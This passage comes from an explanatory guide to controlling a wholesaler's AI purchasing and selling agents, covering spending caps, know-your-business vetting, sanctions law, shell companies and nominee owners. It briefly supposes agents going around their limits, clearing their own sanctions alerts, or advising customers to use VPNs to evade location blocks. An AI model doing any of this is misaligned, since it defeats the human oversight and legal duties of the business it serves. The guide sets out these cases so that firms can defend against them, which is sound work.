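Some strangers may never see the message, because, as FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* points out, a merchant on a platform may receive only an order from a recognised agent. The wholesaler should then ask the platform to display the limit or should not let the agent order through it. In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (2025), Rida suggests using the European Union's digital identity wallets, which can carry an agent's mandate, including how long it lasts, for the other side to verify.

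The wholesaler's conduct also has to match its notice. If it regularly pays for orders without numbers, suppliers can reasonably conclude that the number does not matter. If it learns that a supplier has misunderstood the agent's authority, it should correct the mistake quickly, because a principal who knows of the mistake and takes no reasonable steps to correct it may be liable, according to Open Casebook's *Estoppel* (2024). Keeping and using the cartons could also count as ratification, which means accepting an unauthorised deal afterwards.

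Giving the supplier notice will not recover money that has already left the bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that, under US law, a business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it.

Selling agents raise the same issue with prices and discounts. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business owner who cancelled an order that relied on an invalid discount code from a chatbot, and refunded the deposit. Desai and Riedl mention another company whose owner honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted. A seller can avoid this choice by stating that a price is final only when the order system confirms it.

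### A policy for the wholesaler

The policy below combines a named allowlist with tiers, caps and human approval. Its amounts assume that the 40 largest suppliers receive about half of the $6 million, or roughly $6,250 a month each, and that the other 200 receive about $1,250 a month each.

| Supplier's status | Limit per order | Limit per supplier | What the purchasing agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
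| Established (40 firms) | $5,000 | $15,000 a month | Order the products listed for that supplier |
| Approved (200 firms) | $2,000 | $4,000 a month | Order the products listed for that supplier |
| Trial | $500 for the first order, then $1,200 | $3,000 in total | Place one order at a time |
| Unlisted | None allowed | None allowed | Request quotes, with the standard notice |
| Barred | None allowed | None allowed | Nothing |

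1. **Scope.** The limits apply to orders, contract changes and payments. If a request exceeds a limit, the agent stops and sends it to the purchasing manager. It may not retry the request, split it or look for a way around the limit.
2. **New suppliers.** The agent or any employee may suggest a supplier. The purchasing manager proposes it, and the finance manager admits it to the trial tier after the firm's vetting checks. The agent may reorder only when staff have matched the delivery to the order and recorded 30 days of returns. After three satisfactory orders, the finance manager may move the supplier to the approved tier. All trial suppliers together may receive no more than $10,000 a month.
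3. **Customers.** New customers pay in advance, and the selling agent may accept orders of up to $2,500 from them. After three paid orders, a customer may apply to the finance manager for credit of up to $5,000. The agent refers larger orders and restricted products to the sales manager. It may not sell below the minimum price, and it sends refunds only to the original payment method. It records a reason for every refusal.
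4. **Outside agents.** Any agent may request or provide a quote. A customer's agent may order only through the customer's authenticated account. No outside agent may change bank details or a delivery address. The wholesaler's agents may not hire or instruct another agent unless the finance manager approves it.
5. **Editing the list.** The purchasing manager proposes changes and the finance manager approves them. Neither may do both, and the agents can read the list but not edit it. A new bank account needs the same approval as a new supplier. Either manager may suspend a supplier immediately, but both must agree to restore it. The system records who made each change, when and why.
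6. **Expiry.** Trial entries expire after 180 days, and other supplier entries 12 months after their last review. An entry also expires after six months without an order. A temporary increase in a cap lasts seven days. The purchasing manager receives a warning 30 days before a supplier's entry expires, and an expired supplier becomes unlisted. Barred entries do not expire, but the finance manager reviews them every year.
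7. **Notice.** Every message from the purchasing agent carries the standard notice. Contracts with established and approved suppliers state that only numbered purchase orders bind the wholesaler.

Under this policy, the 50 shell companies could take at most $10,000 in a month, even if they all passed vetting. An approved supplier that turned dishonest could take up to $4,000 in a month, and an established one up to $15,000. The main upkeep is 240 supplier reviews a year, or about five a week.

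If the wholesaler buys its agent from a vendor, it can attach the policy to the vendor contract. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends an "Agent Scope" schedule that lists what the agent may do and when a person must approve its actions. This advice is for vendors, which want the schedule to limit their own liability, so the wholesaler should check that the product can enforce each clause before accepting responsibility for what the agent does.

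## Checking suppliers and customers before approval

Under the wholesaler's policy, the finance manager may admit a new supplier to the trial tier only after vetting it. If the supplier is a company, vetting means a know-your-business (KYB) check. Suppose the purchasing agent has found a new carton maker with good prices and a professional website, and the purchasing manager wants to try it.

### A KYB check from start to finish

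The order of the steps matters because later steps use information from earlier ones. The wholesaler can't screen owners it hasn't identified, and it needs the company's registered name before it can check whether the bank account it has been given belongs to that company.

| Step | Evidence | What software can do alone | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal existence | Official register entry: number, status, address, directors, date of formation | Fetch the entry and compare it with the application | Look into mismatches and very new companies |
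| 2. Applicant's authority | Listing as a director, or a letter signed by one | Match the applicant's name with the listed directors | Call the company on a number found independently |
| 3. Beneficial owners | Ownership chart, share register, identity documents | Read public filings and compare names | Trace ownership that runs through other companies |
| 4. Sanctions | Current official lists | Compare every name with the lists | Decide whether a match is real |
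| 5. Bank account | The bank's name check, or a letter from the bank | Accept an exact match | Resolve near matches |
| 6. Trading record | Accounts, credit report, references, a sample | Collect the documents and compare figures | Speak to other customers and inspect the sample |
| 7. Tax and licences | Tax number, licence, insurance certificate | Look up numbers in official databases | Confirm that the licence and insurance cover the product |

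The wholesaler's software should fetch the register entry itself, because an applicant can alter a certificate before sending it. Draft EU standards, reproduced by Springlex, similarly direct regulated firms to assess how reliable and independent each source is. Even a perfect match doesn't show who is applying, since a fraudster can copy a real company's registration number and address from the register, so the second step includes a phone call to a number that did not come from the application.

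Identifying a company's owners in the United States is harder than recently expected. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), American companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, which will delete the data it holds on US persons. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* dates the final rule to 14 August 2026 and notes that only certain foreign companies registered in the US must still report. Ordinary businesses never had access to that database, so the wholesaler has to ask the carton maker for its owners' names and supporting documents.

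Sanctions screening should cover the owners and directors as well as the company. The wholesaler cannot rely on a clearance certificate from the supplier instead, because OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, issues no such certificates and publishes no "safe list". An "OFAC-approved" badge on a website is therefore fake, and the agent should not accept it as evidence.

The wholesaler can check a supplier's bank account more easily in some countries than in others. Banks in the UK and the euro area offer a service that compares the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. The United States has no universal equivalent, so the wholesaler would need a letter from the supplier's bank or a commercial account-checking service. Some firms send a few cents and ask the supplier to report the amount. A correct answer shows that the supplier can see the account, but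 not that the company owns it.

References can mislead because the supplier chooses whom to name, so the wholesaler should also speak to a customer it finds itself. An honest carton maker may have no record because it is new, and the trial tier's small orders are meant for such suppliers.

Software can confirm on its own that a company legally exists if the register entry matches the application and the company is not very new. It can also complete the bank account check if the names match exactly, and sanctions screening if there are no alerts. The remaining steps need a person to judge whether the evidence is good enough. An AI agent can help by collecting documents and listing contradictions, but ordinary software should trigger every lookup, because agents in *ScamWorld* never consulted other websites even though they had permission to.

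The selling agent's customers need a lighter check if they pay in advance. For a $900 carton order, the wholesaler might confirm that the payment has cleared and screen the customer's name and delivery address. If a customer wants $5,000 of credit, the wholesaler should run the full check and look especially closely at the customer's accounts and payment history. A customer who orders industrial solvents should also show any licence the law requires.

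### Who must check by law

Anti-money-laundering law requires only certain businesses to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In the United States, the rule on identifying a corporate customer's beneficial owners applies to banks, securities broker-dealers, mutual funds and some futures brokers, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN grants exceptive relief to streamline beneficial ownership verification requirements*. Money transmitters, which include many payment firms, have separate duties under the same body of law.

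The list of businesses covered by American anti-money-laundering rules keeps changing. BDO reports that the government has postponed its rule for investment advisers to 2028 and that a court struck down a reporting rule for home sales in March 2026. Issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency, are due to come under anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules by 18 January 2027. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026) cites the new stablecoin law's requirement to treat these issuers as financial institutions. These rules affect AI agents because some payment systems built for them use stablecoins.

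In the European Union, national laws based on a 2015 directive still apply. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will replace much of this national law with directly binding rules from 10 July 2027. It covers banks, payment firms, crypto businesses, accountants and estate agents, among others. Its article *Application of customer due diligence measures* requires them to check a customer when they begin a business relationship, and before an occasional transaction of €10,000 or more. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 cover a similar range of businesses, along with traders that accept very large cash payments.

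A carton wholesaler that avoids large cash deals is on none of these lists. Anti-money-laundering rules don't require it to identify the carton maker's owners, so it can choose how thorough its KYB check should be, but it must still comply with sanctions.

### Sanctions bind every firm

A sanction is a government order that restricts dealings with particular people or companies, or with a whole country or industry. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) states that US sanctions bind everyone under US jurisdiction, including American companies of every kind. OFAC requires them not to break the rules, but it doesn't prescribe a standard screening programme and leaves firms to decide how to comply.

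Civil liability under these rules is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know it was dealing with a barred party. If the purchasing agent pays $1,200 to a carton maker that was added to the sanctions list yesterday, the wholesaler has broken the law even if nobody there knew about the listing. Under the statute behind most US programmes, the maximum penalty in 2025 was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A clean result from a name search is no defence either, since a company that is not on the list can still be barred because of who owns it. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) reports that OFAC now warns firms against relying too heavily on formal ownership.

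OFAC has discretion over whether to penalise a breach and how severely. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that OFAC considers the company's controls at the time, its cooperation, and whether it reported itself. A good KYB file may therefore reduce the penalty, though it cannot remove the liability. Criminal liability, by contrast, requires prosecutors to show that the company acted knowingly or wilfully. A company that avoids screening so as not to find out who it is dealing with may still meet that test.

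Sanctions enforcement also reaches buyers outside banking. In May 2026, OFAC (2026) announced that Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, would pay $275 million to settle apparent breaches of the sanctions on Iran. Adani had bought gas from a Dubai trader that claimed to supply it from Oman and Iraq. OFAC said that warning signs should have alerted Adani that the gas came from Iran, and that the purchases caused US banks to process 32 payments. A search for the trader's name would not have shown where the gas came from. The wholesaler should therefore ask where goods originate when it buys through an intermediary.

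The three jurisdictions differ on what happens to a firm that didn't know:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability without knowledge | Yes | Yes, for breaches since 15 June 2022 | Generally no, if the firm also had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach |
| Maximum civil penalty | About $378,000 or twice the transaction's value, under most programmes (2025) | £1 million or half the value of the breach | Set by each member state |

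Where the table gives two amounts, the greater applies. The British rules come from *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, published by the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). OFSI can also penalise a director or manager whose neglect led to a company's breach, so the wholesaler's managers have a personal reason to care about the agent's settings. Akin's *UK OFSI updates enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* reports a plan to raise the maximum penalty to £2 million or the full value of the breach. The changes that took effect in February 2026 did not include this increase, according to Travers Smith's *UK Sanctions Update*.

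WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) shows how much the move to strict liability matters. In March 2026, OFSI penalised a technology company for two payments to the same entity. OFSI did not treat earlier payments to that entity as breaches, because the company made them before strict liability began.

### When an AI agent makes the deal

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. The US duty falls on the company, whether an employee or a program sends the money. Enzer and colleagues consider an AI agent that pays a digital wallet linked to Iran's central bank. They expect the authorities to ask who authorised the system, who could have stopped the payment and who benefited. They expect the deployer to be pursued first if it funded the wallet, defined the agent's goals or set its spending limits. They are practising lawyers, two of them former prosecutors,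 and made this prediction before any enforcement action of this kind.

OFAC has addressed related problems in cases about ordinary software and customer service. DLA Piper (2026) describes a settlement with a company that supported users of digital assets. Its staff had repeatedly recommended virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to customers whom the company's own location controls had blocked. OFAC signaled that sanctions duties extend to customer support and technical settings, even at a company that does not process the transactions. An AI sales agent trained to solve customers' problems could easily give the same advice.

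British financial regulators have said more about agents, though mainly to the firms they supervise. The chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA will use its existing rules to hold senior managers responsible. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the FCA said in March 2026 that it will consider whether payments made by agents need new rules. Pinsent Masons quotes the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden on questions that are still open, including how users give secure consent and who pays for mistakes or fraud, but the wholesaler must still meet its present duties.

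### Why most alerts are false

Screening software compares names with sanctions lists and raises an alert when two are sufficiently alike. Suppose a firm screens 10,000 parties, of whom 10 are truly barred. The software detects 95% of the barred parties and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Barred | Not barred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
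| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 4.5% of alerts are correct (9.5 ÷ 209.3). Barred parties are so rare that the 2% of permitted parties flagged by mistake far outnumber the 95% of barred parties flagged correctly. If only one of the 10,000 parties were barred, about one alert in 210 would be correct.

A firm can cut false alarms by comparing birth dates and company numbers as well as names. If this reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.2% without affecting detection, there would be about 29 alerts, and nearly a third would be correct. Demanding a closer match between names also reduces alerts, but it lets more barred parties through. Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments on a barred customer's account, according to HSF Kramer's *OFSI imposes monetary penalty for breach of financial sanctions*. The customer had opened the account with a British passport that spelled his name differently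 from the sanctions list, so the software raised no alert. OFSI fined the bank £160,000. In *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), it advises firms to use all available information to improve their screening.

These numbers make it dangerous to let an AI agent clear its own alerts. An agent that dismissed every alert would be right more than 95% of the time, but it would also approve every barred party the software had caught. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how well an agent handles alerts. The deployer should test the agent on known matches, including misspelled ones. The FCA similarly uses artificial data to test name screening at the firms it supervises, according to A-Team Insight.

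When an agent waits for a person to review an alert, nearly all of the parties it delays are innocent. The wholesaler can avoid most of the delay by screening suppliers before they join the allowlist, when no order depends on the result. If an alert comes up later, the agent should buy from another approved supplier in the meantime, and should not try a different payee name or account for the same supplier. If nobody answers within the time allowed, the system should keep the payment on hold, because nobody may have reviewed the alert.

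Enough people must be available to answer alerts. At 15 minutes each, 209 alerts would take one person about 52 hours. Greenberg Traurig's *UK OFSI enforcement underscores need for effective sanctions screening and controls* describes how a British bank, VBL, wrongly closed some alerts as duplicates and moved staff from its front-line reviews to correct the errors. This left too few people on current work, and the bank missed a newly sanctioned customer even though OFSI had sent it a warning. OFSI judged the breach "moderately severe" but imposed no fine.

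Firms often keep a list of false matches so that the same innocent supplier doesn't trigger an alert every week. Mondaq's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* describes an American institution that put a sanctioned customer on such a list because a government licence permitted the dealings. When the licence expired, the customer stayed on the list and the institution kept serving it illegally. BCLP's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* reports OFAC's advice to review these lists regularly and not let an old entry suppress an alert caused by a change to the sanctions list. The wholesaler should record which match a person dismissed and why, and have the dismissal lapse when either party's details change.

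A true match needs a person to handle it, and probably a lawyer, because refusing the deal may not be enough. In the United States, a firm that holds money in which a barred person has an interest must usually freeze it in a separate account. The firm must tell OFAC within ten business days. A selling agent that automatically refunded a barred customer would break the law again. OFAC also requires a report when a firm rejects a prohibited transaction without freezing anything, but OFSI does not, according to the National Law Review.

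### When to check again

A KYB check describes a company as it was on the day of the check. American banks previously had to identify a business customer's owners every time it opened an account. Since February 2026, FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) has let them do this only when the customer opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the information it holds, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. In the last case, the bank can reuse the old information if the customer confirms that it is still correct and the bank has no reason to doubt it.

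The European Union regulation requires regulated firms to update a higher-risk customer's information at least once a year and other customers' information at least every five years, and to review it whenever a customer's relevant circumstances change. The wholesaler reviews its suppliers every year, which is more often than the EU will require a bank to update its information on an ordinary customer.

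Annual reviews are too infrequent to catch new sanctions promptly. Mondaq describes a British case in which a company paid an entity on the day the government sanctioned its owner, and paid it again about a month later. OFSI said the second payment was a significant reason for including the first in the penalty, which suggests OFSI might have tolerated an isolated failure on the first day. Official lists change often, and OFAC offers free email notices of updates. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* advises financial institutions to screen when an account opens, when its details change, at regular intervals and, "most definitely", when money goes out.

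The wholesaler can do the same by having its software screen every approved supplier daily and again just before each payment. Its 240 suppliers, each with two owners or directors, make 720 names to screen. At the 2% rate, the first run would produce about 14 false alarms. Later runs should produce far fewer, because only a change to the lists or to a supplier's details should raise a new alert.

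The other steps need repeating when something relevant changes:

| Change | What the wholesaler should repeat |
|---|---|
| New owner or director | Owners, sanctions and the authority of its contacts |
| New legal entity, even under the same trading name | The whole check |
| New bank account | Bank account and the authority of whoever asked for the change |
| New product or country of origin | Sanctions, licences and insurance |
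| Expired licence or insurance | Tax and licences |
| Overdue accounts or reports of insolvency | Trading record |

Suppliers may not announce these changes, and an agent placing an order may not check for them. The wholesaler's software should compare each supplier's register entry with the stored copy every month, and record when licences and insurance expire. After a change of ownership, legal entity or bank account, it should suspend the supplier until the finance manager has repeated the relevant checks. It should hold payments already due as well as new orders, because an invoice from last month may now be payable to a company with a different owner.

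## Shell companies and hidden owners

The wholesaler can notice a change of owner only if its file names the real owner to begin with. A shell company is a genuine registered company, unlike a fraudster who merely claims to be one, but it can supply a complete file that names someone else as the owner. The wholesaler cannot simply refuse all shell companies, because many serve legitimate purposes, such as holding property, as Zimmerman notes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

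### How a shell company passes each check

Suppose the wholesaler barred a carton seller last year for repeatedly shipping fewer cartons than ordered. The seller's owner now registers a new company in a friend's name and applies again.

| KYB step | How the new company passes | What might still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Its register entry is real | A recent formation date, or an address that many companies share |
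| Applicant's authority | The friend is the listed director and answers the phone | The friend knows little about cartons |
| Beneficial owners | The friend shows a passport and a share certificate | Loans or payments to the real owner, which the wholesaler rarely sees |
| Sanctions | Neither the friend nor the company is on a list | Family or business ties to someone who is |
| Bank account | The account is in the company's name | The real owner can also sign for the account |
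| Trading record | Associates give references and place small orders | Accounts that show no staff, stock or premises |
| Tax and licences | The company obtains a real tax number and insurance | A policy that began days before the application |

Only the ownership evidence is false, and even there the passport is real.

The friend is a nominee director, someone who holds the post on another person's behalf and usually follows that person's instructions. A nominee shareholder does the same with shares. Nominees are legal in many countries, and some foreign firms use them to meet a requirement for a local director. The real owner keeps control through private documents that a company register normally doesn't show, such as a declaration that the friend holds the shares in trust, a power of attorney over the bank account, and a resignation letter the friend has signed but not dated.

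Swedes call such front directors *målvakter*, or goalkeepers. Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* mentions a dead man who held the role in a company later linked to a suspected fraud. An identity check would have caught him, but it would not catch the carton seller's friend, who is alive and has a valid passport.

A sanctioned company can return in the same way. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes a company that the United States had sanctioned for drug trafficking. The company reincorporated under a different name with new nominal owners and continued the same operations. A denylist of company names would not have matched the new name. The wholesaler's denylist should also record each barred supplier's directors, known owners, bank accounts, addresses, phone numbers and web domains, and its software should compare every applicant with all of them.

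### Testing the firms that sell companies

Many people who want a company buy one from an incorporation firm, which files the papers and may also supply an address and nominees. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes the firms as the main point where someone records a shell company's real owner or fails to.

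The researchers posed as customers to test whether the firms followed the rules. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), they used 21 fictitious identities to send more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for anonymous companies. Some of the supposed customers looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The researchers also randomly varied the wording, for example by mentioning international law or offering extra money, so they could compare replies to otherwise similar requests.

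Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. These figures exclude firms that did not reply, some of which may have been screening out a suspicious customer. Some firms might also have asked for documents later, before completing the sale. Even so, a customer who wanted to stay anonymous could email several firms and use the one that asked for the least identification.

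The firms responded to risk less sensibly than the rules intend. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that they replied less often to customers who posed a corruption risk, but that compliance also fell. Offers to pay a premium reduced compliance too, while mentioning international law made no significant difference overall.

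Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 1,639 incorporation firms in 176 countries. Firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens also responded to mentions of international law. The wholesaler should therefore not treat an American or British registration as better evidence of ownership than one from the Cayman Islands.

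The original emails date from 2011 and 2012, and many countries have since changed their rules, though new rules may not change what firms do. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) examines this by comparing results from repeated rounds of the experiment with a record of regulation from 1990 to 2015. The 48% figure is too old to use for estimating how many of today's shell companies are anonymous, but it is a reason not to assume that someone else has already identified a supplier's owner.

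### When a hidden owner makes a company off limits

Hidden owners matter most under sanctions law. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* explains that OFAC treats a company as barred if one or more barred persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on any list.

To apply the rule to a chain of companies, the wholesaler starts at the top. At each company, it adds up the shares held by barred people and by companies that it has already found to be barred. If the total reaches 50%, that company is barred too, and its entire holding counts at the next level down. If the total is below 50%, nothing passes down from that company. In these examples, Ann and Boris are both on the sanctions list, and all other owners are not:

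| Who owns the carton maker | Holding that counts | Barred? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 25%, Boris 25%, others 50% | 25% + 25% = 50% | Yes |
| Ann 49%, others 51% | 49% | No |
| A holding company 50%, others 50%; Ann owns 50% of the holding company | 50% | Yes |
| A holding company 100%; Ann owns 49% of the holding company | 0% | No |
| A holding company 40%, Ann 10%, others 50%; Ann owns 50% of the holding company | 40% + 10% = 50% | Yes |

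Software that multiplied the percentages would get the third example wrong, because Ann's economic share of the carton maker is only 25% (50% of 50%), yet it is barred. In the fourth example, the company is not barred even though her share is larger, at 49%.

British rules, by contrast, apply when a barred person owns more than 50% of a company or controls it by other means, and OFSI does not automatically add together the holdings of unconnected people. The first example might therefore be permitted under British rules but prohibited under American ones.

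A company that passes the 50% test may still be unsafe to deal with. Vladimir Potanin, a sanctioned Russian businessman, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children. None of the foundations was on the sanctions list at the time, but OFAC concluded that Potanin still had an interest in them and stopped their money from passing through US banks. OFAC's warning signs include a transfer to relatives, a price that makes no commercial sense, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and vague answers about the former owner. These signs need human judgement, so if the agent finds one, it should stop and refer the supplier to a person.

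### What ownership registers show in late 2026

Governments could make hidden owners easier to find by requiring companies to report them. The United States no longer requires this of its own companies, and state records seldom fill the gap. *How to Count AIs* notes that the formation papers for a limited liability company in Delaware or Wyoming need not name its owners. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, foreign companies that must still report to it have to name only their foreign owners. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* argues that the exemption is "not necessarily" the end of reporting for domestic companies. The exemption comes from a rule, and the Corporate Transparency Act itself remains in place.

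Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Anyone can search the register at Companies House for a company's directors and its "people with significant control", who include anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Since 18 November 2025, these people have had to verify their identities. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11 November 2026. Companies House also said that better detection had stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations. It plans to mark the register when someone misses the legal deadline, and the wholesaler's software could easily check for that mark.

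Identity checks can expose an invented director. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, by the software firm Shareflo, found 33,675 companies that were late with their annual filing and had at least one director with no sign of verification. Shareflo suspects that many of these directors cannot prove who they are. The evidence is indirect because a late filing does not prove that a director is fake, as Realtid cautions.

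The British checks have gaps as well:

- A real person who acts as a nominee can pass, because verification establishes who the director is and not who gives the orders.
- Mondaq's *Understanding ECCTA* explains that the rules for corporate directors and corporate owners will come later. A company can therefore still appear on the register in one of these roles without the same check.
- The government has postponed checks on people who file papers for companies until at least November 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*.
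- Penalties are small so far. The first three directors convicted under the identity rules received fines of between £80 and £307. One of them had verified his own identity, according to Biometric Update's *Business identity checks face limits*, but had not taken reasonable steps to stop an unverified fellow director from continuing to act.

European Union countries keep ownership registers too, but restrict who may read them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened them to the general public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaign groups, and businesses that are about to deal with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt these access rules. The wholesaler can therefore ask to see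 a German carton maker's entry, but it should apply while vetting the supplier, since an agent cannot wait for a decision in the middle of an order.

Even an accurate register can omit an owner who matters under US sanctions. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will count people who own 25% or more of a company, multiplying holdings along a chain of companies. Suppose Ann, who is under US sanctions, owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, which owns half of the carton maker. Her share of the carton maker is 12.5%, so she would not count as an owner unless she controlled it by other means. OFAC's rule still bars all three companies. The wholesaler should ask for a full ownership chart, not just the names on the register.

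### Companies that house AI agents

An AI agent can add to the problem, because a company may have a named human owner while software makes all its decisions. The US states of Wyoming and Tennessee already allow something close to this, as they recognise organisations that their members govern partly through software.

*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, proposes a new kind of company called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The A-corp's agents would sign their actions with its secret digital key, and a counterparty could check the signature against a public registry before accepting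 an order.

If an A-corp's purchasing agent took $1,200 of cartons and vanished, an investigator could use the signature to identify the A-corp and the registry to find its declared owner. The A-corp could not avoid responsibility by blaming a rogue agent, because the law would treat every signed action as the A-corp's own.

The wholesaler would learn less, because in everyday dealings the credential "need not reveal the principal's identity to the counterparty", much as a shop does not need to know who holds a credit card. A carton seller that the wholesaler had barred could therefore return with a new A-corp and a valid signature. If the registry accepted whichever owner the founders declared, it would also accept a nominee.

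*How to Count AIs* predicts that the costs of registration and capital will discourage AI agents from creating A-corps in large numbers. However, the Insolvency Service reported in June 2026 that three connected businesses had registered more than 8,500 companies at one address in South Croydon. The cost of registration evidently didn't deter them, and software could reduce the cost of the paperwork further.

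Limited liability is another difficulty. If an A-corp with $500 in assets buys $5,000 of cartons on credit and does not pay, the wholesaler can normally recover no more than $500. The proposal relies on courts to hold owners personally liable when they give an A-corp too little capital or use it for fraud. The wholesaler would have to sue, which costs more than most carton orders are worth.

As it stands, the A-corp would expose its owner to the authorities but could add another layer between the owner and the wholesaler. The registry could fix this by verifying owners and disclosing their identities to firms that are about to trade with their A-corps. If privacy concerns ruled that out, the registry could tell the wholesaler whether two A-corps have the same owner without naming the person. The wholesaler could then recognize a supplier that returned through a new A-corp, unless the supplier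 had also changed its nominee.

### Defences that work against a hidden owner

Software can easily check a company's age, but a fraudster can buy an old company. Incorporation firms sell "shelf companies", which they registered years earlier and left unused. The wholesaler should instead check how long the current directors have served and when the company first filed accounts with real sales. A six-year-old company whose only director joined last month deserves the same caution as a new one.

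**Shared details** are hard to avoid for a fraudster who runs dozens of companies, because new addresses, phones, bank accounts and nominees all cost money. Many honest small firms use an incorporation firm's address, so a shared address justifies a closer look but not a refusal. A shared bank account is stronger evidence, because two suppliers that use the same one probably have the same owner. The main innocent explanation is a factoring company, which buys suppliers' unpaid invoices and collects the money itself. The wholesaler can ask to see the factoring agreement.

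When the software finds a link between companies, the purchasing system should treat them as one supplier. Under the wholesaler's policy, 50 trial suppliers could together take $10,000 a month. If the wholesaler knew they had one owner, they would share a trial limit of $3,000 in total. The same rule should apply to customers, because ten linked buyers with $5,000 of credit each could otherwise disappear owing $50,000.

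**Small first orders** reduce the gain from fraud even when the wholesaler never discovers the owner. Suppose a convincing shell company costs $400 to set up, including the nominee's fee. If it takes payment for a $500 first order and ships nothing, its owner gains $100, compared with $4,600 on a $5,000 order.

A fraudster could still deliver three good orders, worth up to $2,900, to reach the approved tier and its limit of $4,000 a month. This would take about three months because of the wait for returns after each delivery. The finance manager should therefore repeat the ownership check before promoting a supplier, when there is also a payment history to examine.

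**Ownership warranties** are contractual promises about who owns a company. The wholesaler could add this to its supplier contracts:

> The supplier confirms that Schedule 1 names everyone who owns or controls the supplier, directly or through others, and that none of them is subject to sanctions. The supplier will report any change before it takes effect. The buyer may suspend orders and payments until it has checked the new details.

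The last sentence is the most useful because it lets the wholesaler stop paying without breaking the contract. Suing a company with no assets over a false promise would recover little. On larger contracts, the wholesaler can ask the named owner for a personal guarantee, which a paid nominee may be reluctant to sign.

A warranty does not protect a buyer that has reason to doubt it. IPI Partners, an American private equity firm, had received written assurances that an investor was neither sanctioned nor acting for anyone who was, and legal advice that the 50% rule did not apply. Jenner & Block report that IPI still paid about $11.5 million to settle with OFAC in December 2025, because its senior executives knew that the money came from a sanctioned Russian. If a message in the purchasing agent's correspondence mentions a different boss or an earlier company name, the wholesaler's software should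 send it to the finance manager, even if there is a signed warranty on file.

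## Relying on a list kept by someone else

Tracing a supplier's owners makes sense for a firm that will receive $25,000 a year, but not for every purchase. Suppose the wholesaler needs an $80 part for a tape dispenser, sold only by firms it has never dealt with. A know-your-business (KYB) check that takes three hours of staff time at $50 an hour would cost $150, nearly twice the price of the part. The wholesaler could instead let its purchasing agent buy from sellers that another organisation has already approved.

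Several kinds of organisation keep such lists. They check different things, and the loss falls on different parties when a check turns out to be wrong:

| Borrowed list | What the keeper checks | Who pays if a listed seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Agentic Directory | Whether a merchant is "legitimate", by criteria Visa did not announce | The merchant or its payment firm, if the buyer wins a card dispute |
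| Marketplace | Usually the seller's identity, registration and bank account | The seller or the marketplace, if a guarantee covers the order |
| Payment platform, such as PayPal | The account holder's identity | The seller or the platform, if buyer protection applies |
| Checkout protocols of OpenAI and Google | Mainly whether the merchant's ordering system works | The merchant, as with any other card sale |
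| Shared supplier database | Company records, and sometimes certificates or site visits | Usually the buyer |

If none of these remedies applies, the buyer bears the loss.

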